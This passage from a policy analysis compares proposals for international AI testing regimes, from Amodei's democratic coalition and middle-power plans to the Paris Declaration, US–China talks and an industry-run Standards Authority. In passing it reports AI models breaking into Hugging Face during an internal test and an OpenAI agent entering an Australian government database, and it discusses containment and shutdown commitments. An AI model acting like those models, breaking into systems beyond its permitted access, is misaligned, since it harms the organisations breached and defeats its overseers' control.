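Members of a club may also accept stricter duties. A government that makes its developers delay a dangerous model worries that foreign rivals will use the time to overtake them. It has less to fear if its main competitors are under the same duty. A club can also reward its members with chips or early access to models, and withhold both from a government that breaks the rules. Still, the rules can be only as strict as the most reluctant essential member will accept, and in a coalition led by the United States, that member might well be the United States.

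The last argument is that a group can start small and grow. Its founders write the rules and get them working, and newcomers accept them without renegotiating. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, began in 1975 with seven countries and now has 48, including China. However, the Soviet Union was one of the seven founders, which makes the group an awkward precedent for a club of democracies.

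### A coalition led by the United States

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out the best-known plan for such a club in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. The plan starts with domestic law. A qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release. Amodei compared this to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that regulates aircraft safety.

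Democracies would then form a coalition to coordinate these policies. Members would share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also defend each other, spread AI's economic benefits within the group and reject AI-powered repression. Testing is a fairly modest part of the plan. Amodei wants compatible standards to reduce the burden on companies and help regulators learn from each other. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, so the coalition itself could not stop a release.

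Amodei wants to make joining the coalition steadily more attractive and staying outside less so, and chips are a large part of what would attract new members. The coalition would begin with democracies that already share its values, then admit less natural partners willing to meet its standards. Ideally the whole world would join. If it did not, Amodei expects the coalition to leave democracies best placed to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. That aim gives those regimes little reason to regard the coalition's safety tests as neutral.

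An earlier plan included both an allied project and global institutions. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that the United States, its allies and Western companies train frontier models together. The project was modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, in which partner countries got different levels of access depending on what they contributed. Belfield compared it with development by private companies or a single government, and ranked it first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he acknowledged that the F-35 became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

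Belfield also proposed an international agency to monitor national rules on frontier AI. Only states whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. He thought the agency could grow out of the Network and the AI summits. In principle, a country outside the alliance could still obtain chips by meeting a common standard, whereas Amodei's coalition would also consider how a government used AI on its own people.

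The United States has practical reasons to want partners. It depends on companies in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan for essential parts of the chip supply chain, and allies could share costs that Belfield expected to reach hundreds of billions of dollars. In return, it would have to share decisions and access to the models. Every extra partner would also make secrets harder to keep.

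### Who would be left out

Ryan (2026) welcomed the domestic half of Amodei's plan but rejected the international half in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Institute, a peace research organisation. Like supporters of open forums, he argued that a closed group would struggle to see risks outside its membership and to win cooperation from countries that had not helped write its rules. He noted that states designed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and its inspections for rivals as well as friends. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying commitments about frontier AI, and the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to be at the centre of standard-setting. A body broader than any one coalition would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them.

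The difficulty of seeing the risks is mainly a reason to include China, but countries without frontier developers also need to be part of the cooperation. Ryan pointed out that developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyber defences leave many of them especially vulnerable. A coalition could meet part of this objection by sending them incident reports and giving them a say in the reporting rules, without sharing its sensitive tests. They would still have no vote on how much risk was tolerable.

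Ryan conceded that broad agreements on inspection are hard to reach. Negotiators spent about a decade on a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He saw this as a reason to start early. Supporters of small groups could equally see it as a reason not to rely on a forum where one powerful government can undo years of work, though a coalition led by that government would be little safer.

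A democratic coalition might also push China into a rival bloc. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called a later version of Amodei's plan an attempt to exclude China from global AI governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubted that China would negotiate after being labelled "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". Falcucci cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate against common threats, but acknowledged that it dealt with the public, not political leaders.

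Blocs were already forming without a coalition, however. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) described how American officials used export controls to decide who could use American models. China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limited to approved users, and its authorities had told people to uninstall Anthropic's models. Shared tests among democracies would probably add little to this split, and Chinese developers could even adopt them. Chip controls are different because they are meant to hold China back. Amodei's plan links the two. Without the chip controls, his coalition would look less threatening to Beijing, but undecided governments would have less reason to accept its tests.

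### How Amodei's plan changed

In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and set out three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. The steps did not have to happen in strict order.

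The June essay did not separately propose talks with China. The September plan did, and it made cooperation among democracies one step towards a wider arrangement. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described the last step as American coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", which meant continuing to deny chips to China. The rest of the new proposal was mainly about American legislation.

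Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticized the September plan for letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This objection is stronger against the September plan, which has companies agreeing on standards, than against the June plan, which would let governments block models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concluded that a deal with China was probably necessary. Any coalition whose tests caused long delays would face the same difficulty, since developers outside it could use the time to catch up.

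An American-led coalition also needs a willing American government. President Trump rejected the September call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto. He was less hostile to outside scrutiny. Later that month, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that, by Amodei's account, supported steps similar to embedding evaluators.

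### Middle powers without Washington

The main reason for forming a coalition of middle powers is doubt about American leadership. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) notes that the order that took two Anthropic models offline in June applied worldwide. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that policy specialists met in Ottawa the same month, under rules that kept most speakers anonymous. One specialist, who had recently visited California, said that people working on frontier models there wanted middle powers to "step up to the plate" because they did not trust their own government on safety. This account is second-hand and anonymous, so it is weak evidence of what such staff generally think.

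Another adviser in Ottawa said that if Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition with more bargaining power. But the two kinds of club compete for some of the same members. At that week's G7 summit, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.

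PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a strategy for middle powers that Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr set out in October. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and European Union members to require pre-release tests and independent audits for access to their combined markets. The countries would also share testing facilities, increase funding for safety institutes and set up a common system for monitoring incidents. LaForge and Orr want them to bring a joint agenda and clear limits for frontier AI to the Geneva summit in June 2027, and hope this would encourage the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards.

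The members would be hard to assemble. India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil were all missing from the September Call when it was published, even though it required much less of its signatories than a joint condition on market access would.

A coalition of states without frontier developers also has little to test before release. Its members can examine a model once it is on sale, and shared laboratories would help them do that well. To test it earlier, they need the developer's cooperation and at least the tolerance of the developer's government. The proposal on market access is meant to secure the developer's cooperation, but it does not address whether the government would allow the testing.

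Another answer is for countries without frontier models to build their own, which *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). The memo, whose lead drafter works at an Oxford research group on AI governance, argues that if these countries rely on American or Chinese systems, a foreign government or company can restrict their access or copy their data, but if they avoid those systems, they fall behind economically and militarily. Models that anyone can download are only a partial solution, because security agencies will probably press developers to stop releasing the most capable ones.

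Abecassis and colleagues want these countries to pool computing power, researchers and data, much as European states did for CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Training a model costs the same however many people later use it, so sharing the cost makes sense. By their figures, however, the United States had computing capacity equal to about 1,079,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in October 2025, while the other G7 countries together had 79,000. They projected that the chips and other hardware for a leading computing cluster would cost about $21 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025. The EU had committed more than €20 billion to its own AI computing centres, while American technology giants were expected to invest about $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone, according to Mint.

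According to the memo, middle powers need not match this spending. DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier with less money, and a partnership could focus on reliable models for industries that value trust. It could also attract researchers, since 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. However, that figure includes people who have already moved to American companies and might return, so it overstates how many are available.

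Even a successful partnership would solve only part of the testing problem. Its members would have full access to their own model and would learn a lot about testing from it, but they would still know little about an unreleased model in San Francisco. They would also add a competitor to a race that many of them want to slow down. The project makes more sense as a source of bargaining power. Abecassis and colleagues say that its models would provide leverage in later negotiations, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve some technological independence only by working together.

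Belfield saw the chip supply chain as another source of leverage for American allies. If the United States shut them out, they could build a joint project with Dutch and East Asian suppliers and slow the American project by withholding those suppliers' products. He considered this very much a second-best option, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence and he doubted that European countries would take over that role.

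### The Paris Declaration, clause by clause

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 combines elements of both approaches. Most of the governments that signed it are middle powers, but several American developers signed it too. It came out of a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron called to follow up on talks at the G7 summit in June. The US treasury secretary took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the United States did not sign.

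The lists of signatories differ. Canada's list had six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies. It added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The declaration is open to new signatories, which may explain the extra governments but not Sakana AI's absence.

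The signatories carefully chose where to "commit" or "agree" to act and where only to "recognize" or "acknowledge" a problem.

| Subject | What the signatories promise | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Common framework for evaluation | To establish one, with a focus on dangerous misuse and loss of control | No deadline, thresholds or specific tests |
| Publication | To publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | No definition of "non-sensitive"; only examples of what the repository could hold |
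| Safety standards | To ensure strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation | No effect where authorities have neither set nor recognised a standard |
| Disclosure | Developers will disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | No required level of detail |
| Independent testing | Developers will support it | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices |
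| Shutdown | Developers will put in place ways to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations within their control |
| Removal of safeguards | Developers acknowledge the risk | No promised action |
| Liability | Governments recognise that laws need to clarify responsibility for large-scale damage, including across borders | No promise to change the law |
| Incident reports | All parties commit to information sharing and early warning | They only recognise the value of common categories and of exploring a new mechanism |
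| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure, confidential channels | Only for concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |

The promise about shutdowns is one of the firmest, and it addresses a weakness of rules that apply only to released products. Such rules would not have helped when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. But developers cannot shut down copies of a model that others have downloaded, so the promise does little about openly published models.

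The clause on independent testing is much weaker. A developer that currently gives outside evaluators a few days with a limited version of its model could call this its existing practice and change nothing. The clause on safety standards sounds stricter, but it depends on national authorities. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important authorities are American, so the US government, which did not sign, would largely decide what the promise meant.

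In the declaration, governments only recognise the need to clarify liability for large-scale harm, although ABC Color, drawing on a statement from the French presidency, reported that they had committed to doing so. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the French statement gave no timetable or penalties. The signatories did not agree on any test result that would require a developer to delay or withdraw a model.

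China and the United States are both missing, as are Google and Meta, as BetaKit pointed out. Germany, Singapore and Australia had signed the September Call but are not on the Dutch list. Even the governments that took part may not want identical rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer exchanges on risk assessment but said states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews.

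The declaration partly supports the claim that small groups move quickly, since less than five months passed between the G7 talks and the signing. It offers little evidence on the other arguments for a club. Bahrain, a monarchy, signed alongside several democracies. Anyone may ask to join and the findings are meant for the public, so members have few benefits to keep from outsiders. Members also accepted few duties strict enough to require such benefits as an incentive.

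The declaration offers middle powers one way to get models to test, which is to deal directly with American developers. But that works only as long as Washington allows it. If the US government again stopped developers from giving foreign testers early access, the declaration would not oblige it to relent, and the companies could reasonably reply that they had promised to support independent testing only "as appropriate".

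## The case for starting with the United States and China

A coalition of democracies would leave out China, and the Paris Declaration lacks both China and the US government. Some analysts would instead start with the governments whose companies can build the most dangerous models, currently the United States and China, whether or not those governments share any values.

The argument for starting with the United States and China is largely about time. If the United States made its developers hold back any model that failed a test, a Chinese developer could still build and release an equally capable one, so the American rule would delay the danger only by the length of the American lead. A Chinese rule without an American one would achieve even less, since American models usually reach a given level first. Adding Canada or Kenya to either rule would hardly change the outcome.

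### How much of the frontier the two countries hold

In September 2026, Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded a group that brings governments and AI laboratories together, estimated that the United States had roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union about 5%. His Korea Times article, *AI race needs a brake pedal*, gives no source for these figures, so they are only a rough guide. They are also a poor measure of who uses the chips, because Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries.

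Estimates of the gap between the two countries' models vary widely. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). That figure comes from Arena, a ranking based on which of two anonymous answers users prefer, so it is a poor guide to whether a model can break into a network. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind". President Trump claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

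Trump had an obvious reason to choose a high number. But the two lower estimates date from before April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it publicly. The gap may have widened since. Measuring the gap in dangerous abilities would require a common test, which the two countries don't have.

The case for talking to China depends partly on how far ahead the United States is in AI. If the lead is only a few months, strict American rules would gain very little time unless China adopted strict rules too. If it is 18 months, the United States could do more alone and would have less reason to make concessions.

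### What the two governments want

The US government wants above all to stay ahead of China in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, called this "of utmost importance" in May and doubted that there would be any talks if China were leading, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). His narrower safety aim was to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. He also wanted to build American practices and values into AI and "roll those out to the world".

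The aim of stopping criminals and terrorists suits both governments because neither has to admit that its own developers are a danger. But that aim would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models acted without any criminal's help. It also raises an awkward question about China's models, because anyone, including criminals, can download most of them and remove the safeguards.

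China asked for technical talks rather than political ones, according to a July Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). It also wants equal treatment from the United States and access to technology. The Fudan researchers wrote that China was willing to discuss safety but unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip purchases as a substitute for fair market access. In May, Washington had reportedly cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. The rules required the US government to receive part of the revenue and the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made China worry about tampering.

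Scott Singer, who studies US–China AI relations at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told ThePrint that Chinese officials had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. This concern gives Beijing a reason, unrelated to chips, to discuss testing.

### The talks, from Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who were keen to get export controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that China seemed to treat the dialogue as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, much like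 earlier talks on climate. The second round of the dialogue never took place, but that November Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that they had agreed to launch a dialogue between the governments. American officials described something more ambitious. Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices, and Trump said he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". The Chinese statement, as the Fudan researchers quoted it, includes neither the protocol nor guardrails.

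Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. The United States proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents, and its trade representative said export controls were not on the AI agenda, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. China's commerce ministry called this round the first AI dialogue and said it took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China had asked for technical talks, but the new dialogue began among trade officials.

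The summit in Washington that week produced the clearest written commitments so far. China's Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", the next exchange in November, and a channel between the two governments for AI incidents. The White House published almost the same wording, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list calls it AI. Neither government's passage on the dialogue mentions testing.

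On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the most direct link between the talks and a testing standard, but it is one government's forecast.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but Xinhua did not report an agreement on this. The next day, Trump announced that the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd's *Bessent* (2026).

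Bessent reported a more specific agreement, that AI should not carry out major military actions without a human involved. Xinhua's account doesn't mention military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Even if both leaders meant what Bessent described, the agreement would govern the use of AI in war and would not require developers to test anything.

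### Starting with test methods

Singer had proposed a narrower agenda on the eve of the Beijing summit. He wanted the governments to begin by discussing how to test models for the most extreme risks, because tests in both countries were immature and mostly unstandardised. They could, for example, compare ways of organising red teams, groups of testers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He thought these talks had become possible because China had begun to take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had built its own evaluations for them, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's.

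He rejected any trade of "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. In their Brookings Institution essay *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also wanted to keep export controls out of the talks, along with Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China to stop publishing its own models. They went further, arguing that the two sides should not negotiate at all. Each would explain how it finds and reduces a risk, then decide for itself what to adopt, without making its precautions depend on the other's.

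They proposed starting with three dangers: cyberattacks, errors that could cause a catastrophe in critical infrastructure, and help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. To avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks, both delegations would need technical experts as well as officials senior enough to act.

Others hoped for more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would place some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, a consultant, thought the talks could define red lines on issues such as cyber operations and stolen models. MacCarthy and Schonander replied that red lines would have to wait until the two sides had built a minimum of trust.

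Their caution makes the talks easier to start, but an exchange of this kind cannot produce a full testing standard. It could lead the two countries to use similar tasks and reports without settling which results are too dangerous or what a developer must do about them. The 2024 nuclear statement, which MacCarthy and Schonander offered as a possible model, worked because each side already wanted to keep humans in control. Neither government has shown that it wants to hold back a valuable model that fails a test.

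### What rivals can share without giving away capability

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) considers whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. The answers depend on the kind of research, and the paper finds that shared protocols and ways to verify commitments may be suitable. Protocols, which are written procedures for tasks such as running a test or responding to an incident, can improve both countries' testing without revealing how to build a stronger model.

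Singer would similarly let the two sides discuss red teaming in general, but not the prompts they use to make models disclose sensitive data. He also thought they should not share specialist knowledge in fields like biology that could increase the risks. He wanted the US government to consult developers first, since their staff are best placed to notice when a harmless-looking detail reveals a secret.

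Some test materials are riskier than they look because they can help a rival. Testers use prompts and tools to draw out a model's abilities, and a rival can use the same ones to get more out of its own models. Test tasks can also be used for training. If a computer can set and score a cyberattack task, a developer can train a model in cyberattack by having it practise the task thousands of times and rewarding each success.

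The two governments could often avoid these problems by sharing a description of the work and keeping the sensitive part at home:

| Material | What a rival could gain | A safer way to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and report formats | Very little | Publish them |
| Rules for containing a model during a test | Little, unless they describe a particular laboratory's network | Share the checks and leave out the network plans |
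| Red-team methods | Some skill in finding weaknesses | Discuss staffing and procedure, but keep successful attacks private |
| Prompts and tools that draw out more ability | Better performance from its own models | Agree on the number of attempts and the budget |
| Dangerous test tasks | Training material, or help with a weapon | Have each side write its own tasks to a common description |
| Scores of unreleased models | Knowledge of how far ahead the other side is | Compare methods on a model that anyone can download |

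American and Chinese testers could each run their methods on the same version of a downloadable model and compare results without learning anything about each other's unreleased systems. If one team found a dangerous ability that the other had missed, both would know that a method needed work. However, the exercise would only check the testers, so it would give neither government any assurance about the models that worry it most.

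Containment rules may be the best place to start. After the summer's break-ins, developers in both countries have reason to want a reliable way to confirm that a test machine is offline, and neither country gains a lead in AI when the other's models escape.

### Doubts about the talks

Many American officials fear that China would use the talks to gather information. They and the leading American developers accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Beijing calls the accusations groundless. Trump said in September that when you are leading "you don't open it up to each other". But a company can distil a model through ordinary access to it, so cancelling the talks would not stop distillation. An exchange about procedures would also reveal much less than the models' outputs do.

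Chinese commentators also suspect American motives. Before the September summit, according to Asia Times (2026), some argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing ground, and predicted that it would tighten controls on China anyway. It did so on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, when the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). China's Foreign Ministry had earlier called American technology leaders' appeals to pace AI development "fear-mongering".

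Either side could also use talks to stall. That would be a serious problem if one side had agreed to slow down in return for promises from the other, because it would need a way to check that those promises were kept. Stalling matters much less in an exchange without concessions, which is a good reason to begin with one. Writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao (2026) argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. Still, even an exchange without concessions could do harm if a government used it as a reason to delay rules at home.

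Other countries have more reason to object, since they would have no say in an agreement between the two largest powers. They could also miss information about incidents that affect them. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government database, an incident channel between the United States and China would not have informed Australia.

Singer answered that the two countries would be laying a foundation for a wider conversation. MacCarthy and Schonander also thought the talks could grow to include others, but only as a network of experts with no power to regulate. China works in wider groups too. It endorsed the Carolina Principles, a G20 text, and Quartz reported that 29 countries had signed on in July 2026 to set up the AI cooperation organisation that China wants to host in Shanghai. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, with 35 members. The two governments could quickly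 spread an agreed test method through these groups, although many of the countries in them would have had no part in writing it.

The talks also depend heavily on two leaders, and Trump often changes his emphasis. Before the September summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After Shenzhen, he said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value".

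Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thượng đỉnh Mỹ* that personal diplomacy mattered, but that the attention to working-level talks and crisis management in the September agreements suggested an effort to give the relationship a more lasting, institutional basis. But the Geneva dialogue also had working-level officials, and it lapsed after a change of president. Its successor is also part of trade consultations, and in September the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. An incident channel with permanent staff on both sides might survive a dispute over tariffs. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

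## The case for standards written by the developers

The United States and China have held AI talks on and off since May 2024 without agreeing on any tests. Some people in the industry would rather have the companies that build frontier models write the testing rules, with governments supervising them or joining later.

The main argument for letting developers write the standards is that they know the most about their models. A developer can switch off a model's safeguards, read its training records and try thousands of ways to get it to show an ability. When Anthropic searched its own test runs for break-ins, nobody outside the company could have done that search without its files.

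Developers may also be able to update rules faster. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis suggested revising a common set of tests about every three months at first, and dropping those that had become too easy. The ISO and IEC committee usually works on a five-year cycle, during which developers would release and replace several generations of models.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that joint testing between AI companies would reveal dangers that one company's testers had missed, and that cooperation could ease the commercial pressure to cut corners on safety. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, which shows that such joint work is possible.

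These are good reasons for developers to help design the tests, but weaker reasons to let them set the thresholds, which determine how much risk the public must bear. And the summer's break-ins happened during tests that these companies had commissioned or run.

### From Hassabis's essay to a planned Authority

In an essay published in July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American standards body, paid for mostly by industry, that would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model scoring above certain levels as "frontier-class". Developers would hand over such models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards.

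At first, the body would write the tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved reliable, developers could release a frontier model in the United States only if it passed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

Hassabis wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board and hoped the body would be running by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He called the US government's sudden order against Anthropic's models in June "a bit of a wake-up call". Developers have a commercial interest in such a body as well as a safety one, since a company can plan a product launch around a 30-day review but not around a sudden order.

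Other technology leaders, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, soon supported the idea, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) contrasted Hassabis's plan with Amodei's stricter proposal for a federal agency that could block a release from its first day.

The Trump administration considered a similar regulator, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), but a draft executive order stalled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach agreement within the industry before the government got involved.

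Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei called publicly for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

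The planned body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define what companies' voluntary safety promises mean in practice, and set qualifications for auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. Some members wanted it to because they thought the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had too few resources to test thoroughly.

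The Authority was still a plan in these accounts from late September. Its founders had listed possible leaders, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as chair, but had not yet approached all of them. They had not decided who could join, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that nobody had explained how it would enforce its rules.

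### How the Authority compares with FINRA

Hassabis took his model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches trading for manipulation, licenses brokers and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). Its members fund it through fees, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

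| Power | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | The Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Yes, mostly with the SEC's approval | Yes, for testing models | Yes, for testing, incident reports and auditors |
| Making firms take part | Firms that sell securities to the public must join | Voluntary at first, later a condition of release in the United States | Membership undecided |
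| Licensing | Examines and registers brokers | None | Would set qualifications for auditors |
| Looking for problems | Monitors trading and inspects firms | Tests models before release | Own testing undecided |
| Punishment | Can fine, suspend or expel | Could keep a model off the American market once testing is mandatory | None set out |
| Resolving disputes | Runs arbitration for investors and brokers | None | None reported |
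| Funding | Mostly members' fees | Mostly industry | Not reported, but presumably the companies |
| Government supervisor | The SEC | The US government | None |

The Authority would lack the features that make self-regulation through FINRA enforceable. A broker that quits FINRA loses the right to deal with the public, whereas a developer that left the Authority might suffer only bad publicity. The SEC can also reject FINRA's rules, hear appeals against its penalties and discipline FINRA itself.

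The number of members matters too. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can expect to write its own rules. The Authority, by contrast, has three founders, and they build many of the models it would set standards for.

Hassabis's original plan was much closer to FINRA because it included federal oversight and an eventual power to keep models off the market. The companies could add both later if the federal government agreed, and some of their representatives still hoped for a relationship with it. Until then, the Authority would be closer to a trade association with a technical staff.

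Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have already founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which funds safety research and has an arrangement for sharing information between companies. Felstead pointed out that few details of that arrangement are public. According to 李, a person who had worked with the forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about AI by setting up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

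### The White House Accord

The US government took on a role, but a looser one than the SEC's. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary commitments. Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

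The six companies promised four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and make sure the models did not break into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked. An external auditor or evaluator would check them again, and an independent board committee would receive the reports and see that the company fixed any problems.

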